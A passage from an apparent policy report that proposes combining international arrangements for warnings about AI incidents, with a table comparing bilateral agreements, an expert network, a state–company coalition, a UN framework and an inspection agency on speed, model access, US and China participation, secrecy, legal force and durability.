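Governments can combine these arrangements. Pairs of states are best placed to exchange urgent and secret warnings now, and the Network's experts can help interpret them. A coalition can get commitments from companies whose governments refuse to act. A UN convention could then extend the basic duty to warn to countries not invited into the other arrangements, while diplomats and engineers work out what an inspection agency could usefully check.

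The ratings below are judgements about what each arrangement could probably achieve, not measurements.

| | Bilateral agreements | The Network with an incident role | Coalition of states and companies | UN framework | Agency with inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Months to agree; hours to warn | About a year to expand; hours to days to advise | Weeks to sign; no alert system yet | A year at best for a narrow convention | Several years to open, decades to gain strong powers |
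| **Access to models** | Good if the host state or developer agrees | Through members' own agreements | Developers' promises, with wide exceptions | None of its own | Strong on paper, if the host states consent |
| **Both the US and China** | Yes, in their own channel | US only | Neither has signed the Paris Declaration | Both are members; they disagree on controls | Essential, but unlikely soon |
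| **Protection of secrets** | Strongest | Moderate; better in small teams of allies | Weak for anything sensitive | Weak if notices go to everyone; better if only affected states get them | Moderate, with strict rules for inspectors |
| **Legal force** | Usually political promises; can be a treaty | None | None | Binding only by treaty or Security Council resolution | Binding on members |
| **When governments change** | Fragile | Has survived, with a narrower purpose | Untested | Durable once in force, though states can leave | Most durable, though states can leave |
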